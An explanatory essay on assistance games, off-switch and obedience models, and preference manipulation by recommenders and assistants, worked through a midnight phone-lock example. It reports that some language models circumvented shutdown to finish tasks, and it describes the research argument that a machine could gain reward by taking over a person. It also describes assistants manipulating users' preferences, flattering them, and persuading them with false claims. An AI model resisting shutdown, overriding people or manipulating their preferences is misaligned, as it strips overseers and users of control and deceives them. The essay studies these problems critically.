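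Each user in the model has two parts. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item in front of it. System 2 looks ahead and decides whether to visit the platform at all. After each item, system 1 wants another with probability p, in which case the user stays regardless of what system 2 prefers. Otherwise system 2 decides. System 2 remains interested after each item with probability q, and once it loses interest, further items are worth nothing to it. While it is interested, an item is worth v̄ on average, and every item takes up time that would be worth W elsewhere.

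A visit therefore has two phases. In the first, which lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, the user gains v̄ − W per item. In the second, system 2 has had enough but system 1 keeps going, for an average of p/(1 − p) items, and the user loses W on each. If the user visits at all, the expected value and length of the session are

value = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p),

length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

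With v̄ = 2 and W = 1, the platform might try the following changes.

| Content | p | q | Session length | Value to user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| Somewhat harder to put down | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
| Much harder to put down | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Hardest the user will accept | 0.83 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |

The last two rows have the same session length, but the user gains nothing in one and 10 in the other. The platform cannot tell them apart by watching sessions. If it can only change p, engagement rises steadily as p increases until the user gains nothing from visiting, and Kleinberg and colleagues prove that sessions are always longest at exactly this point. If p goes any higher, a visit would make the user worse off, so system 2 stops visiting and engagement drops from its maximum to zero.

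Content that is hard to put down may also be more enjoyable, so it isn't always bad for people. Suppose v̄ = 2 + 0.8p, while q stays at 0.8. The value of a session then rises from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, and falls after that. The longest sessions, at about 13.6 items, are again worth nothing. A platform that keeps raising engagement therefore helps its users at first and then harms them, and the session data don't show where the change happens.

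This simple model assumes that items are independent of each other and that using the platform does not change what the user will want later, so it leaves out habit formation. It also assumes that System 2 correctly predicts the value of a visit. This makes the decision to open the app far more informative than anything the user does once it is open, just as choosing a restaurant can reveal more than choosing a meal. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms use small amounts of additional data to learn what their content is like, and they interpret features such as autoplay and enforced breaks as changes in how much control each system has. If users are instead naive about how long they will stay, they will keep opening the app after it has stopped being worth it, and their visits will also mislead the platform.

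Kleinberg and colleagues state that they treat system 2's preferences as the person's actual ones. This is a normative assumption, and the model contains no metapreference that could support it, since system 2 values content and time but has no attitude toward system 1's wants themselves. The assumption seems right for the guest with the potato chips, but for the man who was raised to think of rest as laziness, system 2 may be what makes him leave the garden, and the model would count every further minute he spends there as a loss.

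## Assistants for people who err or give in to temptation

The learners described so far only watch people. An assistant also has to act, and the person it watches can give it orders. If the phone user asks for a lock in the morning and at half past midnight asks the assistant to undo it, the assistant has to turn down one of the two requests.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the usual model for such situations, the assistance game. It has two players, a person and a machine. Both see the state of the world and each other's actions, and both receive the same reward,

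R(s, a_H, a_R; θ),

where s is the state, a_H and a_R are the person's action and the machine's, and θ stands for whatever determines what the person values. Only the person knows θ. The machine starts with a probability for each possible θ and revises these probabilities as it watches. Since its payoff is the person's own reward, the machine has a reason to learn θ and the person has a reason to teach it.

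An action can be evidence of different preferences when the person is teaching the machine. In an example from the paper, a paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ. The person makes two items, and then the machine makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.52, someone working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1. A machine that saw this and expected people to act as if they were alone would conclude that paperclips are better by some unknown margin, and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If the person instead makes one of each, the machine can infer that they are nearly indifferent and make 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.04 on their own items but gains 3.2 on the machine's. Similarly, the phone user might request a lock that they expect to undo, because the assistant can learn something about them from the request.

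In the original game, θ never changes and has no layers, and the best pair of policies relies on the person to carry out their half perfectly. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a much faster way to solve such games, which also relaxes the assumption that the person is rational. In the paper's larger simulated games, the person's best policy again included teaching.

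If people can make mistakes, the machine needs a model of how they plan before it can interpret their actions. It also has to decide whether to follow orders that may be mistakes.

### Leaving the decision to the user

Suppose keeping the app locked has a value of 10 if the morning request is the one the user endorses, and −4 if they have truly changed their mind. Unlocking the app has a value of 0. The assistant gives each possibility a probability of one half.

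*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a choice of this form, in which a machine can carry out an action, drop it, or announce it and let the person decide. If the assistant keeps the lock without consulting the user, the expected value is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = 3. If it leaves the decision to a user who never errs, the lock stays when it is worth 10 and goes when it is worth −4, so the expected value is 5. Deferring to a person who never errs is never worse than acting, and it is strictly better whenever the machine is unsure whether the action is good or bad, because the person's decision provides information about what they value.

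For a person who sometimes errs, the paper uses the model of noisy choice. The person lets an action worth U go ahead with probability

1/(1 + exp(−U/τ)),

where a larger τ means more errors. The table applies this to the lock, and adds a user who endorses the lock but gives in to temptation nine nights out of ten.

| User at midnight | Keeps a lock worth 10 | Keeps a lock that costs 4 | Value of leaving it to the user |
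|---|---|---|---|
| Never errs | 100% | 0% | 5.0 |
| Errs a little (τ = 4) | 92% | 27% | 4.1 |
| Errs a lot (τ = 20) | 62% | 45% | 2.2 |
| Gives in to temptation | 10% | 0% | 0.5 |

Keeping the lock without asking is worth 3, so the assistant should defer to the first two users and overrule the other two.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general rule for a machine whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring over the best alternative is

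σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(correction).

Here π(U) is the probability that the person lets the action go ahead, π′ is how fast that probability rises as the action gets better, and a correction is a decision that goes against the machine's best guess. The first term is large when the machine is uncertain and the person responds to what is good for them. The second is the loss the machine would expect if corrections came at random. If people are, on average, more likely to block an action the better it is, the first term is negative and the machine should never defer. A user who reliably takes the worse option at night would be an example.

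The paper's example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the passenger's judgement is poor, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. Designers can't solve the problem by making every machine very unsure of itself. In the paper's simulations, a machine served its users best when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty did more harm when the machine had more options. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same trade-off, in which a machine that is too uncertain defers readily but is too inefficient to be useful.

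A machine's incentive to defer also depends on who knows more. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) considers players who each see only part of the situation. A machine that sees everything the person sees has no incentive to defer, even if the person is rational. Yet giving the machine less information, or the person more, can make the machine defer less. At midnight, the phone user may know that tomorrow's meeting is off when the assistant doesn't, while the assistant has a month of records that the user is unlikely to be thinking about. The assistant's reason to defer comes from what the user knows, so it weakens as the assistant gets access to the user's calendar and messages.

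### Obedience to imperfect people

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a longer relationship in which a person gives a series of orders and a robot decides each time whether to obey. The paper proves that the best possible robot obeys every order if and only if the person is rational. A rational person's order is the best action under every reward function that fits their orders so far, so the robot can't improve on it. If the person sometimes errs, the robot can estimate what they value from many orders and recognise an order that doesn't fit. For example, if the phone user asks for a lock on 27 mornings and presses the button beside it on the next, the robot can set the lock anyway.

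Milli and colleagues call the gain over plain obedience the autonomy advantage. It is eventually larger for people who make more mistakes, but it also takes longer to appear because their orders carry less information.

These results assume that the robot's model of the person is right. In simulations with ten actions and ten features that could matter to the person, the researchers removed some features from the robot's model or added irrelevant ones. A robot with extra features obeyed more often than it should have but still did better than one that always obeyed. A robot with missing features obeyed too little and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Suppose the assistant's model covers only sleep and the enjoyment of videos. While the user's father is in hospital, relatives send news through the app, and the user asks the assistant to unlock it, turn up the sound and play nothing.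 No combination of liking sleep and liking videos would explain that order, so the assistant would take it for a mistake.

Milli and colleagues propose a test for whether the robot's model is missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders regardless of its own estimate of the best action. For each order, it checks whether some reward function within its model would make that order the best action. If the model has the right features, such a function nearly always exists, so if the robot often fails to find one, it should go on obeying. In the simulations, this test recovered some of the loss from missing features and did not reduce performance when none were missing. Milli and colleagues advise erring on the side of obedience until models of people improve.

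The test would not detect temptation, because a love of videos easily explains requests to unlock the app at midnight, and the requests are too regular to look like noise. A robot that models people as noisy would conclude that the user wants the app open at night. One of the robot's estimation methods works equally well when it misjudges how noisy the person is, but that helps only if the person's errors are noise. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that people's errors are not noise, and cite Evans and colleagues' model of naive and sophisticated planners as a step towards a better one.

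### The case for taking over

A robot that can improve on a person's orders might do better still by taking control of the person. Armstrong and Mindermann call this the "darker side" of the argument for disobedience. In an appendix to their impossibility paper, they describe a machine that chooses at the start whether to let the person follow their own policy or replace it with one that is best for a reward function the machine chooses. The replacement could represent anything from manipulative advertising to brain surgery.

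If a person plans imperfectly, their policy gets less reward than the best policy for their reward function. The machine can choose that same reward function, replace the person's policy with the best one, and gain the difference in reward. On the temptation account, the phone user sleeps well on three nights out of thirty. If a good night is worth 1, the user gets a reward of 3 a month when left alone and 30 under the machine's control. A machine that gets better at recognising people's mistakes can therefore gain more reward by preventing them.

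A machine can have reason to override even a person who plans perfectly. Suppose a person can earn 10 by their real reward function over 1,000 decisions. The machine could impose a different reward function that is easy to satisfy, so that the person earns 1,000 by the imposed function but only 5 by the real one. If the machine assigns a 1% probability to the imposed function having been correct all along, overriding the person has an expected value of 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 5 = 14.95, which is more than 10. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Pascal's wager, in which a small chance of an enormous reward outweighs everything else.

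Armstrong and Mindermann define overriding as putting a person in a situation where the person's policy leads to high regret. By this definition, an assistant that turns the phone user into a perfect sleeper does not override them, but one that leaves them to scroll does. Most people would say the reverse. They acknowledge the problem and attribute it to ideas such as mental integrity and self-determination, which their formalism does not yet capture.

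One could add a penalty for overruling the user. If every refusal carries a penalty of 3, keeping the lock is worth 7 if the user has not changed their mind and −7 if they have, so the assistant should keep it only if it is more likely than not that they have not. But someone has to choose the size of the penalty, and a large enough benefit will always outweigh it.

### The midnight request

Ignoring that extra loss, let p be the probability that the user still endorses the morning request. The expected value of keeping the lock is 10p − 4(1 − p), which is positive when p exceeds 4/14, or about 0.29. This threshold is low enough that the assistant refuses at p = 0.3, although seven out of ten such refusals go to someone who has truly changed their mind. If the loss from a wrong refusal were 40 instead of 4, as it might be with a parent in hospital, p would have to exceed 0.8.

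The request to unlock is evidence about p, but its strength depends on how the user plans. Suppose tomorrow is a public holiday, so the assistant starts with a p of only 25%, and then it receives the midnight request. Earlier in the evening, the user also said "I wish I didn't want these videos", which the assistant judges to be three times as likely from someone who still endorses the lock as from someone who doesn't. The table covers the same four users as before.

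| Assumed planner | p after the request | p after the request and the remark | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never errs | 0% | 0% | Unlock |
| Errs a little (τ = 4) | 3% | 9% | Unlock |
| Errs a lot (τ = 20) | 19% | 41% | Keep the lock |
| Gives in to temptation | 23% | 47% | Keep the lock |

A user who never errs would ask to unlock the app only after a change of mind, so the request proves that one has occurred. A user who gives in to temptation nine nights out of ten would probably ask whether or not they had changed their mind, so the request lowers p only slightly. The assistant would still unlock the app on the evidence of the request alone, but the user's stated metapreference leads it to keep the app locked. The metapreference also reverses the decision for a user who errs a lot, whose request is only weak evidence of a change of mind. It doesn't change the decision if the assistant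 assumes that the user errs only a little or never.

The factor of three is an assumption about what such remarks mean. The man raised to see rest as laziness would say "I wish I didn't want to sit in the garden" whether or not he stood by a plan to work on Sunday. For him the factor is close to one, and the assistant learns almost nothing from his metapreference about which plan he endorses. To set the factor for a particular person, the assistant needs a history of their remarks and later evidence of what they stood by, and the designers have to decide what counts as evidence.

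A metapreference could also change the stakes. In Armstrong's synthesis, the wish not to want the videos would lower the weight of the craving, and so reduce the loss from refusing. If that loss fell from 4 to 2, the bar would drop to 2/12, or about 0.17. However, the loss of 4 applies only if the user has truly changed their mind, and such a user may no longer disown the craving. If they have withdrawn last evening's remark, it would be a mistake to use it to discount their pleasure.

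Before deciding, the assistant can ask the user again. If the user always answered truthfully, the assistant would keep the lock exactly when it was worth 10, for an expected value of 10p. At p = 47% that is 4.7, compared with 2.6 for keeping the lock without asking. But the same person is answering at the same hour, and someone who gives in nine times out of ten will probably also insist nine times out of ten. The assistant would then keep the lock after either answer, so asking would add no value.

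At this p, asking is useful only if fewer than 44% of the users who endorse the lock would still insist on opening the app. A ten-minute wait might lower the share enough. If it fell to 30%, the assistant could unlock the app for anyone who still insisted, and the question would be worth about 0.7, minus any loss from the wait. Asking in the morning would get a better answer, which would come too late for that night but could improve the estimate for the next.

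The user may also learn that saying "I've really changed my mind" opens the app, and will then say it when tempted. The standard assistance game can't represent this because both players share one reward. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, study a machine that serves several people with different rewards, and show that each may gain by misleading it. They don't consider conflict within one person, but one can treat the morning user and the midnight user as two people in their game. When the machine's actions matter much more to people than the demonstrations it learns from, only two kinds of deterministic rule leave nobody with a reason to mislead it. One puts a single person in charge, and the other restricts the machine to two possible outcomes.

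A choice between locking and unlocking is of the second kind. If the assistant could instead pick a compromise bedtime, each side would have a reason to exaggerate. Fickinger and colleagues also find that people mislead less when doing so has an immediate downside for them, which further supports the ten-minute wait.

### Assistance research since late 2025

Three recent papers extend assistance games to less idealised people. None of them represents a metapreference or a temptation.

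In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) allow preferences to change. In each round, the person sees their current preference and acts, the machine sees the action and responds, and both receive a reward that depends on all three. The paper gives algorithms for both players that eventually earn at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the total reward from the best fixed pair of policies chosen with hindsight. The shortfall from this level over T rounds grows roughly as T^(3/4), or as T^(1/2) if the players share a code in advance. Halving the average shortfall per round therefore takes about sixteen times as many rounds without the code and four times as many with it. The researchers also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better fraction, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

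This model represents neither a metapreference nor a cognitive limit. It treats the phone user's morning and midnight preferences as equally good and alternating, so an assistant that sets and removes the lock whenever the user asks would meet the benchmark perfectly. The machine also observes the reward after each round, so someone has to decide whether the user scores a night of videos at one in the morning or at breakfast. The guarantees hold only if the whole sequence of preferences is fixed before the game starts. The paper shows that what the players can learn is fundamentally limited if preferences can respond to earlier rounds, as a craving might grow with every video.

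Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, do include a cognitive limit. Their assistant suggests changes to a piece of work, such as a design or some code, and the user accepts or rejects each one. People may reject a good suggestion because it is too much to check. The probability of acceptance is

σ(κ · [gain − ρ · g(d)]),

where σ turns any number into a probability, κ is how decisively the user responds, d is how far the suggestion departs from the current version, g turns that distance into a burden, and ρ is how heavily the burden weighs on this user. Let κ be 1, ρ be 0.3 and g(d) be d². The user accepts a small change with a gain of 2 at distance 1 about 85% of the time. They accept a larger change with a gain of 4 at distance 4 only 31% of the time.

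A rejection can therefore mean that the suggestion was bad or that it was hard to judge. Zhu and colleagues prove that the user will probably reject the suggestions that reveal most about ρ. In one of their examples, the user is more likely to reject a suggestion than accept it beyond distance 2, and the most informative distance is about 3, where the user accepts 18% of the time. Their planner looks two suggestions ahead and accounts for what it would learn from each possible answer.

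They tested it on simulated users, with 200 runs per condition. In the first task, the assistant could make five suggestions to guide the user along a shared path and then down whichever of four branches the user secretly preferred. When suggestions were hard to evaluate, their planner succeeded in 51.5% of runs, compared with 21.5% and 20% for two methods that consider only the next suggestion. A planner that knew the user's parameters succeeded in 99%. When suggestions were easy to evaluate, their planner had no advantage. In a second task with two suggestions, their planner succeeded in 81.5% of runs, compared with 55.5% for a planner that looked equally far ahead but ignored what it would learn from the first answer.

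A model that can attribute a rejected suggestion to its complexity, and not just to the user's values, could help an assistant talk to a tired person. Someone on their phone at midnight may reject a plan with a new bedtime, a charger in the kitchen and a list of exceptions only because they are too tired to read it. An assistant that knows this can suggest ten more minutes instead. But the model has no other explanation for a rejection, so if the user refuses because of a craving they don't endorse, the assistant will wrongly conclude that they don't value sleep or that the suggestion was too complicated.

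In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) model a person who is rational within the limits of their abilities. They consider this more realistic than the model in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, in which an irrational person picks whatever is worst for them. They prove that, with a person of limited ability, a machine will stay under supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what the person values.

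Their second result concerns incomplete preferences, where a person can't rank two options but doesn't regard them as equal either. If a machine forces them to choose, they may pick one today and the other tomorrow, and the machine will misclassify this as poor reasoning. The phone user might reverse their choices for this reason, rather than from temptation, if they have never settled how videos compare with sleep. But the regularity of the reversals counts against this explanation, since someone choosing at random would not ask for the lock on 27 mornings and break their resolution on 27 nights.

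The third result is about shutdown. Benavoli and colleagues cite experiments in which several large language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes circumvented a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. If obeying a shutdown instruction has a finite value, a valuable enough task will outweigh it. They therefore give the instruction lexical priority, so the machine compares actions first by whether they obey the instruction and considers the task only to break ties. Such utilities are "non-Archimedean" because no number of gains on the task can add up to the value of obeying. They call the result a layered utility, but its layers rank instructions and tasks, and none contains a person's view of their own desires.

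Under lexical priority, the assistant would decide the midnight request without using any probabilities. If the instruction to unlock takes priority, the assistant always unlocks the app, and the lock is little more than a reminder. If the instruction to lock takes priority, the app stays closed even on a night when the user's relatives are sending news from the hospital.

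## Metapreferences as limits on how an assistant may change a person

An assistant that locks or unlocks an app doesn't change what the phone user wants, but one that talks to the user every day can. If its designers reward it for satisfying the user, it may score best by making the user easier to satisfy.

Suppose the assistant earns a point for every night on which the user gets what they want. The user wants to be asleep by midnight, and the assistant's reminders work on half the nights. It could instead spend a fortnight persuading the user that sleep is overrated. It earns nothing during that time, but if the persuasion works, the user gets what they want every night afterwards. By the 28th night, the assistant has as many points as it would have earned with reminders, and after a year it has 351, compared with about 182 for the reminders.

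Carroll and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this. They consider a person with two possible states of mind and a system that can move the person irreversibly from the first to the second. If the system can earn a higher average reward after the move than it ever could without it, and it plans far enough ahead, then maximising the person's moment-by-moment satisfaction requires making the move. They also continue the story of Alice, who asked her assistant to refuse her unhealthy food. In training, the assistant learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfied her more than encouraging good habits, so Alice ends up eating badly and feeling fine about it.

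Shortening the planning horizon removes some of these incentives but can create others. A recommender that plans only one step ahead will serve clickbait, because it does not account for readers becoming disillusioned the following week.

Another approach forbids certain ways of changing a person, whatever reward they would bring. Metapreferences then determine which policies the assistant may use. In Armstrong's synthesis, metapreferences only changed the weights in a sum, so a large enough gain elsewhere could outweigh them.

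### Welcome and unwelcome changes

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that limits on how a system may change a person can't work without information about what people want to want. One person may be glad that a recommender gave them a taste for opera, while another resents that one gave them a taste for angry political videos. Knowing that a recommender caused both changes doesn't show which was welcome.

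They criticise three proposals on these grounds. Tom Everitt and colleagues (2021) would have the system serve the preferences that the user would have had without ever using it. The system can't alter those preferences, so it gains nothing by trying. The second proposal penalises preference changes that would not have happened "naturally". In the third, Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt (2022) identify the causal path from a recommendation through the user's preferences to the system's reward, and prevent the system from using that path to pursue its goals. None of these methods involves asking the user anything. Under the first, the new opera lover would keep getting recommendations suited to their old tastes.

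The first proposal has a further weakness, which Carroll and colleagues illustrate with Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. He would be miserable as one, but without encouragement he never tries. An assistant that serves the preferences he would have had without the assistant will urge him to become a poet, and he will come to hate poetry. The assistant changes Derek's preferences by pushing him into that life, even though changing them was not its goal.

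Asking about metapreferences takes some care because, as Ashton and Franklin point out, someone with a guilty pleasure does not necessarily want to lose it. They distinguish disapproval of a present preference from a wish about one's future preferences, such as one author's wish to like mushrooms. If a recommender never suggests mushroom dishes because his record shows that he dislikes mushrooms, it can fail him without changing his preferences.

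People also care how their preferences change. The phone user might be happy to lose the craving by taking up running with a friend, but furious to find that the assistant had been secretly adding dull videos to the feed for a month. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, call these attitudes "preference-change preferences". They cite the view that subliminal influence is wrong because it leaves people unable to understand why they have their preferences. Openness may not be enough, since Ashton and Franklin hold that a system can manipulate people who know exactly what it is doing.

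The paper on preference change, which Armstrong co-wrote, includes a qualification also found in his own agenda, that a weak metapreference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference. This is hard to reconcile with using metapreferences as limits. A limit based on a weak metapreference would still block whatever it forbids, unless the designers set a minimum strength for metapreferences to count.

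### Penalising unnatural changes

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) contains the second of the three proposals that Ashton and Franklin criticise. It defines a natural change in a user's preferences as one that would have occurred if the user had seen random recommendations.

They tested the idea on simulated users. Tastes and items are directions on a circle, and an item is more engaging the closer it lies to the user's taste. Users start with tastes near 130° and gradually adopt whatever tastes suit the content they expect to see. They choose less randomly when their tastes are near 80° or 270°, so a recommender can get more engagement by moving them there, which gives it an incentive to do so.

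The penalised recommenders give equal weight to engagement as judged by the user's current tastes, their original tastes, and the tastes they would have developed naturally. The table gives average totals over a series of recommendations.

| Recommender | By current tastes | By original tastes | By natural tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
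| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Far-sighted, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the far-sighted recommender gets the most engagement by showing content that would have been worthless to users given their initial preferences. The penalty largely prevents this but lowers engagement by about 30%, a loss that Carroll and colleagues call slight but few companies would.

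The penalised recommender also did well on measures it was trained to maximise. The experiment therefore shows that designers can keep people's tastes close to a chosen baseline, but not whether those people would have objected to the changes the penalty prevented. The researchers also chose a setting that rewards manipulation, and acknowledge that real users are more complicated.

A company could not observe its users' tastes directly, so the researchers repeated the test with a model of the users learned from their clicks. The learned model still ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one. But when they also trained the unpenalised recommender on this model, the model estimated that recommender's total over the three measures at 7.17, while the true total was 3.36. A company relying on the model would have seen the problem but badly underestimated it.

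### When earlier and later selves disagree

The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues replaces the single reward function of a standard decision process with a family of them. The person has a cognitive state θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and moods, and each θ has its own reward function R_θ. The system's action affects both the next situation s′ and the person's next cognitive state θ′:

(s′, θ′) ~ T(· | s, θ, a).

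In one of their examples, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. A nudge leaves her energised for the next period, and leaving her alone makes her tired again. When tired, she values being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100. When energised, she values being left alone at −100 and a nudge at 100, and she applies these values even to times when she is tired.

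Over two periods, the totals are as follows.

| Plan | Judged by tired Diana | Judged by energised Diana | Each period judged as she lives it | Judged by whoever she is at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never nudge | 20 | −200 | 20 | 20 |
| Nudge twice | −200 | 200 | 0 | 200 |

Nudging only once is never the best option. The two Dianas disagree completely, and the other two columns give conflicting results. Adding a third period changes the result in the column that scores each period as Diana lives it, because never nudging then scores 30 and nudging every time scores 100.

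Designers who use existing training methods tend to end up with one of the columns without having chosen it. A recommender that learns from clicks scores each moment as the user experiences it. Chatbot training, in which people rate a response after reading it, is closer to the last column, and it rewards a system for winning people over with flattery. Designers who learn a reward function once and then optimise it give the first Diana permanent authority. If they had learned it from her just after a workout, the trainer would keep nudging her indefinitely.

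Carroll and colleagues also propose a cautious rule under which the system may act only if every possible self is at least as happy with its policy π as with no action at all:

E[total R_θ under π] ≥ E[total R_θ under no action], for every θ.

Tired Diana prefers 20 to −200, so the trainer must leave her on the couch. In many settings this rule permits nothing but inaction.

Bob's recommender can turn him into a conspiracy theorist. He now wants never to see conspiracy content, but if he became a conspiracy theorist he would always want to see it. The numbers are the same as Diana's. Someone who thinks the trainer should nudge Diana but the recommender should leave Bob alone cannot get both answers from any formula that uses only these numbers.

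Metapreferences could distinguish the two cases. Diana may well wish she felt like exercising, while Bob would be appalled to learn what he might become. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot explicitly represent such attitudes, because its reward functions score actions, not changes from one reward function to another. They suggest that representing these attitudes could help capture legitimacy and autonomy.

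Designers could add metapreferences as a limit, so that the system may change a person only in ways the person approves of beforehand. This would protect Bob by removing every plan that shows him conspiracy theories, leaving only the option of not changing him. For Diana the limit would remove nothing, so the designers would still have to choose a column, and the limit would give the trainer no reason to help her.

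### The constraints in *Constructive Alignment*

*Constructive Alignment* places several limits of this kind in one model. The state at time t consists of the world x, the person's layered preferences θ and their beliefs b. It changes in response to the system's action a and the "interaction structure" m, meaning the way the system presents information and asks questions:

(xₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁, bₜ₊₁) ~ P(· | xₜ, θₜ, bₜ, aₜ, mₜ).

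Designers and institutions set m, and the trained system chooses a. If a "keep watching" button is twice the size of the "stop" button, the designers are responsible for how that difference affects people's habits.

The system is meant to maximise R*, the person's true well-being over the whole course of events, which includes how well their life goes and how far it satisfies their preferences. Nobody can observe R*, so the system relies on an estimate, and its actions can shift the preferences and beliefs behind that estimate. Kanwal and Tran therefore allow only policies that meet constraints they call meta-preferences.

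| Constraint | What it requires | Formal version |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Little conflict between the layers of a person's preferences | Σ γᵗ·(conflict at t) ≤ ε |
| Reflective endorsement | Little regret at a later time T | Regret at T ≤ ε′ |
| Bounded influence | Only small, slow shifts away from a baseline | Σ Δ(t) ≤ B, and each Δ(t) ≤ δ |
| Epistemic integrity | No increase in factual errors that shape preferences | Expected error at t + 1 ≤ error at t |
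| Empowerment | Keeping the person's options open when the system is unsure what they want | None given |

Here γ sets the weight given to later conflict, and Δ(t) is the distance between the person's expected preferences under the system's policy and under the baseline.

The paper reports no experiments and leaves the measures of conflict and regret, the tolerances and the baseline for others to specify. The framework can still be applied to two hypothetical assistants, one that talks the phone user out of caring about sleep and one that helps them lose the craving for videos. Both end the conflict between the two desires and leave the user with no regrets. If the shifts are equally large, they use the same amount of the influence budget. Epistemic integrity bars the first assistant from lying about sleep, but the assistant could instead make only true remarks about the pleasures of staying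 up late.

So all four formal constraints can treat the two assistants alike. The estimate of well-being might favour the second assistant, since lack of sleep is bad for people, but the constraints were added because the system can distort that estimate. The most obvious difference between the assistants is that the user wanted one change and not the other, and none of the four formulas has a term for whether the user wanted the change. Ashton and Franklin's complaint about penalties for unnatural shifts also applies to bounded influence.

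The formula for bounded influence also discourages lasting changes, including the ones people work hardest for, because it adds up the distance at every step. A lasting shift of 1 uses up a budget of 10 in ten steps, and a temporary shift of 5 uses up the same amount in two. The formula also compares expected preferences, so a policy with an even chance of doubling or eliminating the phone user's craving would count as having no influence.

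The designers choose the constraints, which Kanwal and Tran say are "not uniquely correct" and reflect normative choices informed by evidence about how people form preferences. This makes "meta-preferences" a confusing name for the constraints, since a metapreference usually belongs to a particular person. For example, a phone user who longs for a complete change of character has a metapreference that bounded influence would frustrate.

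The choice of baseline also matters a great deal. Kanwal and Tran accept that no intervention is a poor baseline when a person is already on a harmful course, as in addiction, and that a human tutor may be a better baseline in education. For the phone user, the baseline might be evenings without an assistant, without a phone, or with a blunt friend, and each would permit the assistant to do different things.

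### When metapreferences can shift as well

Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender that could predict its effects on people should ask for their consent before changing them, much as film classifications warn viewers about a film's content. It could also show people what it has inferred about them. Someone who watched a few musicals from the 1970s could then say whether they want the recommender to treat them as a fan of such films.

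They concede that this would not end manipulation, because the system could first change the user's metapreferences and then change the preferences with the user's approval. In the example with points, suppose the assistant needs two extra weeks to make the user welcome caring less about sleep. It then catches up on the 56th night instead of the 28th, but it still finishes the year with 337 points against 182, so requiring consent slows manipulation without removing the incentive for it.

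Ashton and Franklin expect metapreferences to be more stable than preferences. Passing a fast-food restaurant changes what people want for lunch but not their wish to be healthy, although a chronic illness may change even that wish. They say it is unknown how easily a recommender could change it. The restaurant example is a weak test of stability because passing a restaurant involves no attempt to talk anyone out of wanting to be healthy.

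Designers could record a person's metapreferences at the start and hold the assistant to them. This removes the assistant's incentive to change them later, but it risks locking in views that the person would have outgrown. If a man learned as a boy that rest is laziness, the assistant would still be protecting that belief in his old age. Designers could instead use the person's latest metapreferences, which brings the incentive back, or require the person's earlier and later selves to agree, which often rules out doing anything. Adding a third layer of preferences, about how metapreferences may change, raises the same question about that layer.

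### How persuasive AI systems already are

All this matters more because AI systems can be good at changing minds. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with skilled people in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations in total. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a statement about UK policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat with a person or an AI system that was trying to persuade them.

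The AI systems moved people 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public and 4.6 points further than elite debaters. The debaters had chosen the issues, researched them for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. Coaching them with the AI system that had beaten them did not close the gap. Among participants who initially opposed the statement, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

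In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with an AI system raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with a neutral chat. Professional canvassers, from a firm that had fundraised for the same charity for years, raised it by 6.6 pence.

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they provide. They wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12.

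Participants were poor judges of whether those claims were true. The share of false claims barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants thought their partner had made things up, and false claims were as strongly associated with feeling that they had learned a lot as true claims were. A rule like epistemic integrity would therefore need someone other than the user to check what the assistant says. Asking users whether they welcomed a change of mind may not help much if they feel better informed after being misled.

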